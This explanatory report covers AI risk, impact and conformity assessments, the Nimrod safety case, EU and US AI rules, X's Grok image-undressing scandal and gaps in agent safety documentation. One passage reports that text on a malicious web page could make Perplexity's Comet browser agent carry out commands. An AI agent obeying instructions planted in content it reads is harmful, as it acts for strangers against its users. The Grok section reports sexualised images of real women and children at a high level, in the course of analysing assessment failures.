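# How AI risk assessments miss the hazards of deployed systems, and how to make them adequate

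## What an AI risk assessment is, and when it is adequate

In an AI risk assessment, an organisation identifies how an AI system could cause harm, estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be, decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and documents this work. Companies that develop AI systems and the hospitals, employers and public bodies that use them carry out these assessments, often because the law requires it. An impact assessment is a risk assessment that focuses on how a system affects people and their rights, and the organisation that uses the system usually does it. A conformity assessment is a check, before a product is sold or used, that it meets the legal requirements for its class.

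The practice began outside AI. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) traces impact assessments to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which required developers of a project to document their choices and the reasons for them. British industry uses a similar method, the safety case. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, defines one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Britain introduced safety case regulations for offshore oil installations in 1992, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

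### The benefits assistant and the basic terms

A hypothetical national benefits agency has a chat assistant on its website. A software company built the assistant around a language model, a program that has learned to write replies from a great deal of text. The company is the provider, the party that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the agency is the deployer, the party that uses the system in its own work. The assistant handles 2 million conversations a month. At launch, all it does is answer questions using the agency's published guidance. Six months later, the agency lets it remember earlier conversations, file claims and change them. If a claimant mentions a new job in the chat, the assistant may now change the record the agency uses to calculate their payment.

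A hazard is a property or behaviour of a system, in its setting, that can lead to harm. For example, the assistant sometimes quotes last year's income limit. Harm is actual injury or loss to people, property, rights or the environment. A widower suffers harm if he reads the old limit, concludes that he earns too much and never claims money he is legally entitled to. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

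A safeguard is anything that makes the harm rarer or milder, such as a filter that checks every figure in a reply against the current guidance. Suppose that without the filter, someone loses a month's payment in one conversation in 10,000. At 2 million conversations a month, that is 200 people. If the filter stops nine in ten of these errors, 20 people a month still lose a payment. Those 20 losses are the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable.

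### The steps of an assessment

*CAP 760* (2010), guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, divides risk assessment into seven steps, from describing the system to documenting a safety case. A team assessing the benefits assistant would follow much the same order.

The agency's project team and the provider's engineers first write down which model the assistant runs on, what documents it draws on, what it can do, and who talks to it in what circumstances. Then they list hazards with the help of caseworkers and welfare advisers. Engineers know that the model sometimes invents an answer, caseworkers know which rules claimants misread, and welfare advisers know what a stopped payment does to a household. At this point the team should also open a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the measures against each, as the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* advises for British military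 projects.

For each hazard, the team estimates severity and likelihood. The CAA treats these as separate steps, starting with severity. Caseworkers can judge how much harm a month without money does, but estimating likelihood requires testing and, after launch, data from real conversations. Engineers and service managers then choose safeguards, and the team estimates the risk again, taking those safeguards into account.

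Next, someone accepts or refuses the residual risk. In the agency, this should be a senior official with the authority to delay or stop the launch, and preferably not the manager whose deadline depends on the decision. This official is the first reader of the record. The helpline staff and the engineers who maintain the assistant also need it, and a regulator, an auditor or a court may ask for it later, depending on the law. The Ministry of Defence adds that safety decisions should be written down because staff move on and large organisations are poor at retaining knowledge.

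Teams keep revising a risk assessment for as long as the system is in use. Under the Ministry of Defence procedure, they keep the hazard log for the whole life of the system and review it at regular intervals. When a hazard no longer applies, they mark it closed but leave it in the log. When the benefits agency decides to let the assistant change claims, its team has to go back to the description and repeat the steps.

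### Formal completeness and adequacy

An assessment is formally complete when it has an entry in every field that the rules require. It is adequate when it lists the hazards that matter (coverage), estimates them about right (accuracy) and describes the system now in use (currency). Someone who knows nothing about the system can quickly check that an assessment is complete, but judging whether it is adequate requires knowledge of the system and the people who use it.

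The agency's assessment could fail on coverage even if the team carefully completes every field on the form. If the fields cover only privacy, security and discrimination, nobody will write down the hazard that people give up a valid claim after the system gives them a wrong answer.

An assessment can also fail on accuracy, when the team lists wrong answers as a hazard but underestimates how often they occur. Suppose the team tests the assistant on 500 questions its own staff wrote in tidy official English, and finds one harmful error, a rate of 0.2%. Real claimants write in fragments and mix up two benefits in one sentence, and the rate for their questions is 2%. The document then implies 4,000 harmful errors a month when there are 40,000.

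A risk assessment can become outdated without anyone making a mistake. At launch, the team correctly writes that a wrong answer may mislead a claimant but cannot alter a claim. Six months later, the assistant can update claims. A claimant types that she has stopped working Saturdays, and the assistant records that she has stopped working. Every field in the assessment is still filled in, but the statement that a wrong answer cannot alter a claim is now false.

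### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who investigated the causes for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and collected in a bay of the fuselage, where a hot-air duct ignited it. On that account, as the Military Aviation Authority points out, no part had failed, the aircraft was in the condition its designers intended, and the crew flew it correctly, so the hazard came from how the parts were arranged.

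Regulations from 2002 required a safety case for the aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the extract in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The Military Aviation Authority has since compared the safety case's entries with the facts.

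| Entry in the safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the zone | The zone had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only during engine start | It was in use throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some ducting had none, and some insulation was in poor condition |
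| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | There were 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The leak rate is a failure of accuracy. The entry about the duct looks more like a failure of currency. British Aerospace added the air-conditioning pack in about 1979, ten years after the first Nimrod entered service, so the entry may once have been true. The assessment also failed on coverage because it missed a valve just forward of the bay that could release fuel during refuelling, although experience in service had already shown that fuel from this valve could run back along the fuselage and get inside the aircraft.

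They did list the danger of fire from the duct, as Hazard H73. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary of the Review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified", like many of the other hazards (40% of all hazards were open and 30% unclassified). At the handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that the task was done. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read the reports. Later the ministry's team wrongly classified H73 as "Tolerable".

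Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and a "tickbox" exercise. He explained that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they documented a conclusion they already held. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he described the general result as "paper safety". Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Anyone who flew the aircraft could have corrected the entry about the duct.

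He also concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He made that judgement with hindsight, and by his own account budget cuts, reorganisation and an ageing fleet with a heavier workload also contributed to the accident. Still, the judgement seems fair, because the leaks were on record and maintainers had seen them. The Nimrod was not an isolated case. Haddon-Cave recalls that the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that operators left their safety cases to consultants, and that auditors followed paper trails when they should have checked what was actually happening. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, now includes the Review's list of shortcomings in its guide for inspectors. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the ministry write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews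 and maintainers, keep them short, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

### Why documents drift from harms

Better diligence would have saved the Nimrod safety case, but *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that diligent assessors also face. It argues that nobody observes an "impact" directly. Assessors construct it by comparing the world with a project to an imagined world without it, in units that they and their overseers have agreed on. The impact is a proxy for the harm, and it may be a poor one. An environmental assessment, for example, measures the extra pollutant in a river but not the harms, which are illness, inedible crops and the loss of a place to enjoy clean water.

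Their starkest example is the human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility carried out for the company in 2018. The assessment listed the risk that accounts spreading hate speech might escape removal as an impact on the right to security, but it did not mention the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. A second example is a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its designers wanted to find children in danger, but they trained it to predict whether officials would receive another report about a child or place the child in foster care. Both outcomes are actions of agencies, so they do not include abuse that no agency notices.

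The same thing would happen at the benefits agency. It can count correct answers, so it will probably report the share of answers that are correct. But the assistant's logs don't show when someone falls behind on rent after believing a wrong answer.

Metcalf and colleagues call this problem the "assessor's regress". The agency needs a list of harms to know whether its assessment covers the right ones, but it relies on the assessment to produce that list. They see one way out, a forum that can question the assessor and demand changes to the system, and that draws on several kinds of expertise and on the people the system affects. A company that judges its own assessment has no such forum. The argument is conceptual and rests on a handful of cases. The Allegheny tool, for example, never went through an algorithmic impact assessment, and Facebook did remove accounts of Myanmar's military after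 public pressure and the report. The argument therefore explains how a gap between impact and harm opens, but not how large it usually is.

Selbst looks for the cause inside the organisation. Companies have the information that an assessment needs, so the law has to be loosely worded and leave them discretion. They then interpret the duty in terms they already use, such as litigation exposure and reputation. They appoint officers, hold trainings and adopt checklists. People come to treat these measures as compliance even where they change nothing, and judges eventually accept them as evidence of it. Selbst discusses this cycle as "legal managerialism", drawing on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's studies of employment discrimination law and Ari Waldman's of privacy law. In 2021 he could only predict that it would extend to AI, though early research on ethics teams in technology companies was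 consistent with that. His subject is private companies, but he notes that public agencies also bend policy, towards their main mission rather than profit. An agency whose mission is to pay claims quickly might well come to treat the assessment as just another step to complete before launch.

His remedy is for legislators to write concrete minimum standards into the law, including which kinds of harm an assessment must count, because a company can reinterpret only what is vague. The drawback is that companies may then aim for the minimum and treat the regulator as an opponent. Metcalf and colleagues partly disagree with him, because they hold that no regulator knows enough about affected communities to set the list of impacts on its own. The two positions are compatible if the law sets a minimum list and a forum can add to it. Without those additions, the benefits agency could ignore any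 harm the legislators had not thought of.

Selbst expects less from assessments than many of their advocates do. He thinks they are more useful as a source of knowledge, and doubts that they will soon improve design at companies that want only to comply. Policymakers know little about which design choices lead to which harms, and they can learn from the documents even if many companies comply badly. Courts can also use them to decide whether an employer is at fault for a discriminatory hiring model, since a judge needs to know why the employer chose one measure of a good employee over another and whether it tested alternatives. When Selbst wrote, no regulation gave the employer a reason to record this. Over a longer period, he thinks the industry's habits may change as companies copy the leading ones and professional staff carry their norms from job to job, though he concedes that hollow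 procedures spread the same way. On this view, even a failed assessment of the benefits assistant has some value if an investigator can later learn from it which hazards the team considered and why it dismissed them.

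## What the law requires to be assessed, updated and reviewed

Selbst wanted legislators to set concrete minimum standards for assessments in law. Many now have, but the laws differ on who must do the assessment, which harms it must cover and whether anyone outside the organisation looks at the result.

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws, and it places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These are AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and stand-alone systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The table's entries for the Act follow Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the text with this year's amendments marked. Other laws apply to the developers of the largest general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products.

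### The main regimes in December 2026

| Regime | Who must assess | What is in scope | First assessment due | Update | Who checks | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, risk management (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk system | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Before sale or use | Throughout the system's life | Provider; regulators on request | Nothing |
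| EU AI Act, fundamental rights impact assessment (from December 2027) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems | Harm to people from the deployer's use of a listed high-risk system | Before first use | When the deployer considers it outdated | Regulator receives the results | A summary, from public bodies |
| EU AI Act, conformity assessment (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider of a high-risk system | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Before sale or use | After a substantial modification | Usually the provider; an outside body for some biometric systems and products | Declaration of conformity, for most listed uses |
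| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models (voluntary, since August 2025) | Signatories with the most capable models | Large-scale "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons | Before release | Yes, on set triggers | EU AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries, where necessary |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Illegal content and risks to rights, elections, health and minors | Four months after designation | Yearly, and before critical new features | Outside auditor, yearly | Assessment and audit reports |
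| GDPR, data protection impact assessment | The organisation that decides how and why to use personal data | Data use likely to pose a high risk to people | Before the data use starts | When the risk changes | Regulator, if high risk remains | Nothing |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services that host users' content, and search services | Illegal content; content harmful to children | 2025 for existing services; within three months for new ones | Before significant changes | Ofcom, the regulator | Summaries, from the largest services |
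| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Large developers of frontier models | Catastrophic risk | By the release of a new model | Yearly review of the framework | State emergency office receives summaries | Safety framework and summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Catastrophic risk | By the release of a new model | Yearly review of the framework | New state office | Safety framework and summaries |
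| Colorado's AI law (from January 2027) | Nobody | Automated tools in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | None | None | Attorney general enforces other duties | No assessment |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | Before launch | On a schedule, and when functions change | Peer reviewers, above the lowest impact level | The results |
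| US federal rules for high-impact AI (memorandum M-25-21) | Federal agencies | AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects | Before use; April 2026 for existing systems | Periodically | Reviewer inside the agency | A list of uses, without the assessments |

Colorado's 2024 law would have required organisations that use AI in important decisions to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version requires companies to notify people and explain adverse decisions, but it does not require any assessment.

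Laws on frontier models cover only extreme harm. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The benefits assistant may well run on a model that its developer has assessed under this law. That assessment will not cover stopped payments, and the agency cannot use it in place of its own assessment.

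DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 of the Code requires a developer to allocate four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The AI Act requires less of a deployer such as the benefits agency, whose fundamental rights impact assessment must describe its "arrangements for internal governance" in case a risk materialises. The agency could meet that requirement without naming anyone who has the authority to switch the assistant off.

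### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

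The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, a delay of a year. Some other duties were not delayed. For example, Clancy (2026) notes in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that since August 2026, people have had to be told when they are using a chatbot.

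The exemption for older systems may matter more than the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exemption also covers copies sold later, as long as the provider lawfully sold at least one copy before that date and leaves the design unchanged. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore go on selling it for years without the risk management system that a competitor entering the market a month later would need. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private employers.

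Several smaller changes affect what ends up in the documents:

- A deployer can now copy relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment into its fundamental rights impact assessment, or refer to them. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must also produce a questionnaire for the latter, with an automated tool.
- Providers with fewer than 750 employees can use a simplified form for technical documentation, subject to the financial limits that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists.
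- A provider that relies on one of the Act's exemptions for a system in a listed use must still register it publicly and name the exemption, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Authorities can ask for the full reasoning.

The first change saves the agency from writing the same description twice. But DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) warns that the two assessments have different purposes and scopes, so copying works only where the data protection document covers the point. An agency in a hurry could still fill most of the questionnaire with text about data security.

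### The dispute over the delay

The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The Act sets its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to standards. A provider that follows the official standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, a provider must work out for itself what the law requires and defend its answer to a regulator, and providers of biometric systems must also hire an outside body to check their conformity instead of checking it themselves.

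The Commission asked the European standards organisations for these texts in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as finished and the rest as still in development. The lawmakers add in the recitals that member states were slow to set up national authorities, and that keeping the old date risked raising costs significantly.

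The size of those costs is less clear. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This second-hand figure is at best a rough guide, because the extra cost of compliance depends heavily on how much testing a provider already does. If it is about right, the burden varies greatly with the size of the operation. The benefits assistant handles 24 million conversations a year, so even the upper figure would add less than a fifth of a cent per conversation in the first year. A start-up with three high-risk products would have to pay up to €121,200, possibly before its first sale.

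Mills also notes that the extra time does not reduce the cost of complying. The delay saves money only if the standards arrive and make the work cheaper, and the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines. If they miss the next one, companies can make the same case for another postponement in 2027.

The case against the delay is that it leaves people less protected for another 16 months or more, while employers, lenders and public bodies can bring in systems the EU classes as high-risk without doing the assessments it considers necessary. In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core rules while AI was developing so fast, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, according to Uuk (2026),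 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The missing standards also justify only part of the delay. A company may reasonably want a standard before it certifies the accuracy of a medical device, but a benefits agency can describe who will use its assistant, how a wrong answer could hurt them and where they can complain without one. The fundamental rights impact assessment consists largely of such descriptions. It also draws on the provider's instructions for use, which the Omnibus postponed too, but the agency could have asked for that information by contract. The lawmakers could have kept the 2026 date for this assessment and postponed only the technical duties. The exemption for older systems is harder to defend than the delay, because it rewards companies for launching early and leaving the design alone, even where a redesign would make the system safer.

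### Which documents the benefits assistant needs

If the benefits agency is in an EU country and the high-risk duties already apply, the documents it needs depend mainly on whether the assistant counts as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

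At launch, the assistant only answers questions from published guidance, so it is probably outside this class. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, has no example that exactly matches the assistant. But it excludes chat support that helps people understand a credit application, because such support plays no part in the lender's decision, and the same reasoning should apply to benefits guidance. The agency would need a data protection impact assessment if the data use is likely to pose a high risk, which is plausible when claimants type in details of their health and income. It would also have to make sure claimants know they are talking to a machine. The AI Act requires no risk assessment of the assistant at this stage.

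Six months later the assistant can file and change claims, and it is less clear whether it is high-risk. The Commission doesn't treat some systems that suggest support services and pre-fill applications as high-risk, so filing claims alone might not make the assistant high-risk, but changing them might. The provider could argue that the assistant only passes on a fact and the payment software does the calculating. But the Commission exempts tools that summarise or translate a claimant's information partly because a caseworker checks the result before deciding, and nobody checks what the assistant writes into the record. The safer reading is that the assistant is now high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on the question were still a draft when it opened them for comment in May 2026, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk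 AI systems* (2026) reported.

The agency would then need the following documents, some of which the software company has to write.

| Document | Who writes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Agency | Risks from the use of claimants' personal data, now including the memory of earlier conversations |
| Risk management file and technical documentation | Provider | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with tests and safeguards |
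| Conformity assessment and declaration | Provider | A check that the system, its documentation and the company's quality management meet the Act's requirements |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Accuracy, known limits, foreseeable misuse and how staff should oversee the system |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Agency | How the agency will use the system, whom it may harm, who oversees it and how people can complain |
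| Entries in the EU database | Provider and agency | The system and its purpose, and summaries of the agency's two impact assessments |
| Model documentation | Developer of the underlying model | What the model can and cannot do, for the company that builds on it |

No outside body has to approve any of this before the assistant goes live. For benefits systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and the agency sends its completed questionnaire to the regulator but need not wait for an answer. The Commission can bring in outside assessors for such systems later.

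Who counts as the provider depends on who made the change. If the software company designed the new functions and supplied them as a high-risk product, it is the provider. If the agency connected the assistant to its claims database itself, it changed the system's purpose, and the agency is legally the provider from then on. It must then write the risk management file and the technical documentation in addition to its own two assessments. The company must help with documentation, share known failure modes and give access for testing, and the Omnibus made it possible to fine a company that refuses. That duty disappears if the company clearly specified beforehand, for example in a sentence of the contract, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The agency could then have to assess a system whose inner workings it has never seen.

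### Hazards that no document clearly covers

The clearest gap is the case of the widower who reads last year's income limit and never claims, even though this is the most obvious way for the assistant to hurt someone at launch. The assistant is probably not high-risk at that point, so the AI Act doesn't require the company or the agency to assess the danger. The data protection assessment is also unlikely to include it, because he may have asked a general question without giving any personal data, and the harm comes from wrong guidance rather than from anything the agency did with his information.

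Other hazards can be missing from both the company's assessment and the agency's. The Act limits the risk management of the company, as provider, to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Suppose the agency closes half its telephone lines because the assistant now answers most questions, and people who cannot use a chat window wait for hours. The company cannot fix that by changing the software. The agency has to describe how it will use the assistant and whom that use may harm, but it could reasonably treat the closure as a separate staffing decision and leave it out.

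A similar problem arises when several systems work in a chain. The assistant records that a claimant has stopped working when she has only given up her Saturday shifts. The payment software then pays her too much, and four months later another department demands the money back. The provider should list the wrong entry as a risk, and its technical documentation must describe how the assistant interacts with other software, but the agency, not the provider, controls the payment software and the debt collection. The agency could follow the error from start to finish in its fundamental rights impact assessment if it counts debt collection as part of the process in which it uses the assistant, but the Act does not settle whether debt collection is part of that process.

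Timing may create the largest gap. If the agency launches the assistant in January 2027 and adds the new powers in July, both steps come before the high-risk duties begin. Unless the design changes significantly after 2 December 2027, the agency and the company have until 2 August 2030 to comply. In the 37 months from July 2027 to August 2030, the assistant would handle about 74 million conversations while able to change people's claims, and these EU rules would require only one risk assessment of it, the one about personal data.

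## Choosing what the assessment covers

The scope of an assessment is the set of components, uses, people and kinds of harm it examines. The law often lets the organisation choose the scope, as with debt collection at the benefits agency. A team doesn't look for hazards outside the scope, and careful work in later steps will not make up for that omission.

The team first decides whether to examine the model alone or the whole product, and which connected tools and services to include. It then chooses which uses to consider, whether to include people who never use the system, and which kinds of harm to look for. It also decides whether to cover testing and internal use or only what happens after public release. The narrower option for each choice nearly always saves work at the time.

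### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), the social network X has deployed it in various ways since 2024, for example to let users generate text and images and to add context to their posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X, as a large platform, to assess its own risks every year.

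X has produced three annual reports under that law. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of them mentions or assesses Grok. Grok was on the platform by the time of the latest report, though perhaps not the earliest. Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between the two services that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system. Either way, X should have included it. X itself decided to leave Grok out, much as employers decide for themselves whether New York City's law on hiring tools covers them.

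The reports also covered a narrow range of harms. X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform, which leaves out a child who has never had an account but whose photograph someone else uploads. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item", on the grounds that its controls were managing the risk.

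In late December 2025, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit images posted on the platform with one click. Use of the feature surged on 29 December. People uploaded or picked out photographs of real women and children and told Grok to undress them or put them in sexual poses. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

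The most detailed figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The centre, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. Researchers also checked the images of children by hand and confirmed 101 in which the person was clearly under 18. At these rates, the full 4.6 million would include about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 of children.

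The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The centre also defined "sexualised" broadly enough to include swimwear. Because it did not study the prompts or the original pictures, it could not tell how many people had consented or how many pictures were sexualised before Grok edited them. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but the centre does not. The New York Times (2026) made a separate, deliberately conservative estimate that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The two counts differ by more than a million, but even the lower one is very large for a period of days.

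The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, had already sent X a request for information about Grok on 19 September 2025. It included questions about antisemitic content that Grok had generated that summer, according to the press release that IT-Online reprinted. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, including illegal content, gender-based violence, and damage to physical and mental health. It is also examining whether X sent it a separate risk assessment before deploying those functions, as the law requires for critical new features. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euronews (2026) that the Commission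 was also analysing risks of Grok beyond the image feature.

Jones (2026) reported in *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot* that X pointed in response to its statement of 14 January. According to that statement, xAI had restricted image editing and blocked images of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming them. A senior Commission official welcomed the changes but said that they did not resolve all the risks, and that there were grounds to believe X had made no separate assessment when it rolled out Grok's functions in Europe. After X's change, the standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on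 the Grok platform in June.

The Commission's proceedings have not established a breach. Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open on 3 December 2026, and Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, was still publishing updates on its own Grok investigation in mid-October. In an earlier, separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 and accepted its remedies in July 2026, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports.

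It is hard to know whether a wider scope would have prevented the abuse. An annual report that covered Grok could not have described a feature that did not exist yet. But Grok could already generate images, so anyone who examined it had reason to ask what users would do with pictures of real people. A company can also identify a danger and launch anyway. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a team that small could hardly have assessed much. But leaving Grok out meant outsiders had no written judgement about it to challenge before December.

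### The model, the product and its tools

Developers of large models usually test them before release and publish the results in a document called a model card or system card. A deployer may be inclined to rely on that document because one set of tests can serve every product that uses the model, and a small agency could not repeat them.

Testing the model alone misses the many errors that come from the rest of the product. The benefits assistant's search component selects a page of guidance and passes it to the model. If it picks last year's page in 1% of conversations, the model will accurately summarise the wrong page, and 20,000 conversations a month will contain outdated advice. A test that gives the model the correct page each time would find none of these errors. Testing the whole product does find them, but the team has to repeat some tests whenever the search component, the instructions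 or the guidance changes, and needs access to parts that belong to the provider.

This gap is widest for agents, which are model-based systems that plan tasks and use tools to carry them out with limited human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 entries for each. Eight of the 45 concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 such entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

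| What developers had published | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| No results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For most of the others, any safety document is about the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues consider this a problem because dangerous behaviour in an agent also comes from its planning, tools, memory and policies. For example, Perplexity's Comet is a browser that can act on web pages by itself, and in 2025 security researchers showed that text on a malicious page could make Comet carry out commands. Someone who only questions the underlying model is unlikely to discover this, because the danger comes from the browser passing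 the model text that a stranger wrote.

The counts cover only what companies publish. Some of the 25 may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so the Index may well miss some work. Either way, a deployer that relies on published documents lacks the test results, so the agency has to ask the provider for them or run its own tests.

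Often neither side can assess the whole system alone. The Index describes this problem with HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. The benefits agency and its software company have the same problem, so they should agree on the scope and write down which of them examines each part. Otherwise each may assume that the other has tested what happens when the assistant changes a claim.

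Assessing every tool takes a lot of work, because hazards can come from combinations. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and an agent may use three or four in a row. It is sensible to start with the tools that can change something outside the conversation. For the assistant, that means the connection to the claims database, and then the payment software and debt collection that act on the data in it. The search component can only read, so its errors do less damage until the assistant acts on them.

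### Uses and people

An organisation can assess a system's intended use, its foreseeable misuse, or the way people actually use it. Intended use is the easiest to describe, since it is already in the contract and the marketing material. Designers have also taken the most care with it, so an assessment that covers only intended use will probably make the system look safer than it is.

The European Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements shows how far actual use can diverge from intended use. The advertising system on Facebook and Instagram is meant for businesses to sell things, but scammers use it to show fake videos in which public figures claim to have made money from an investment. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive advertisements produced billions of views in the EU. Meta had identified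 the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through four annual assessments. The Commission objects that Meta did not sufficiently examine the specific tactics that scammers use repeatedly. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them.

A scope can also be so general that it fits any company in the industry. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the case of the online marketplace Temu. The European Commission fined Temu €200 million after finding that it had relied on general information about e-commerce and had not examined its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. Few organisations face penalties of that size, but the case shows that such a general scope can cost the assessed company money as well as hurt other people.

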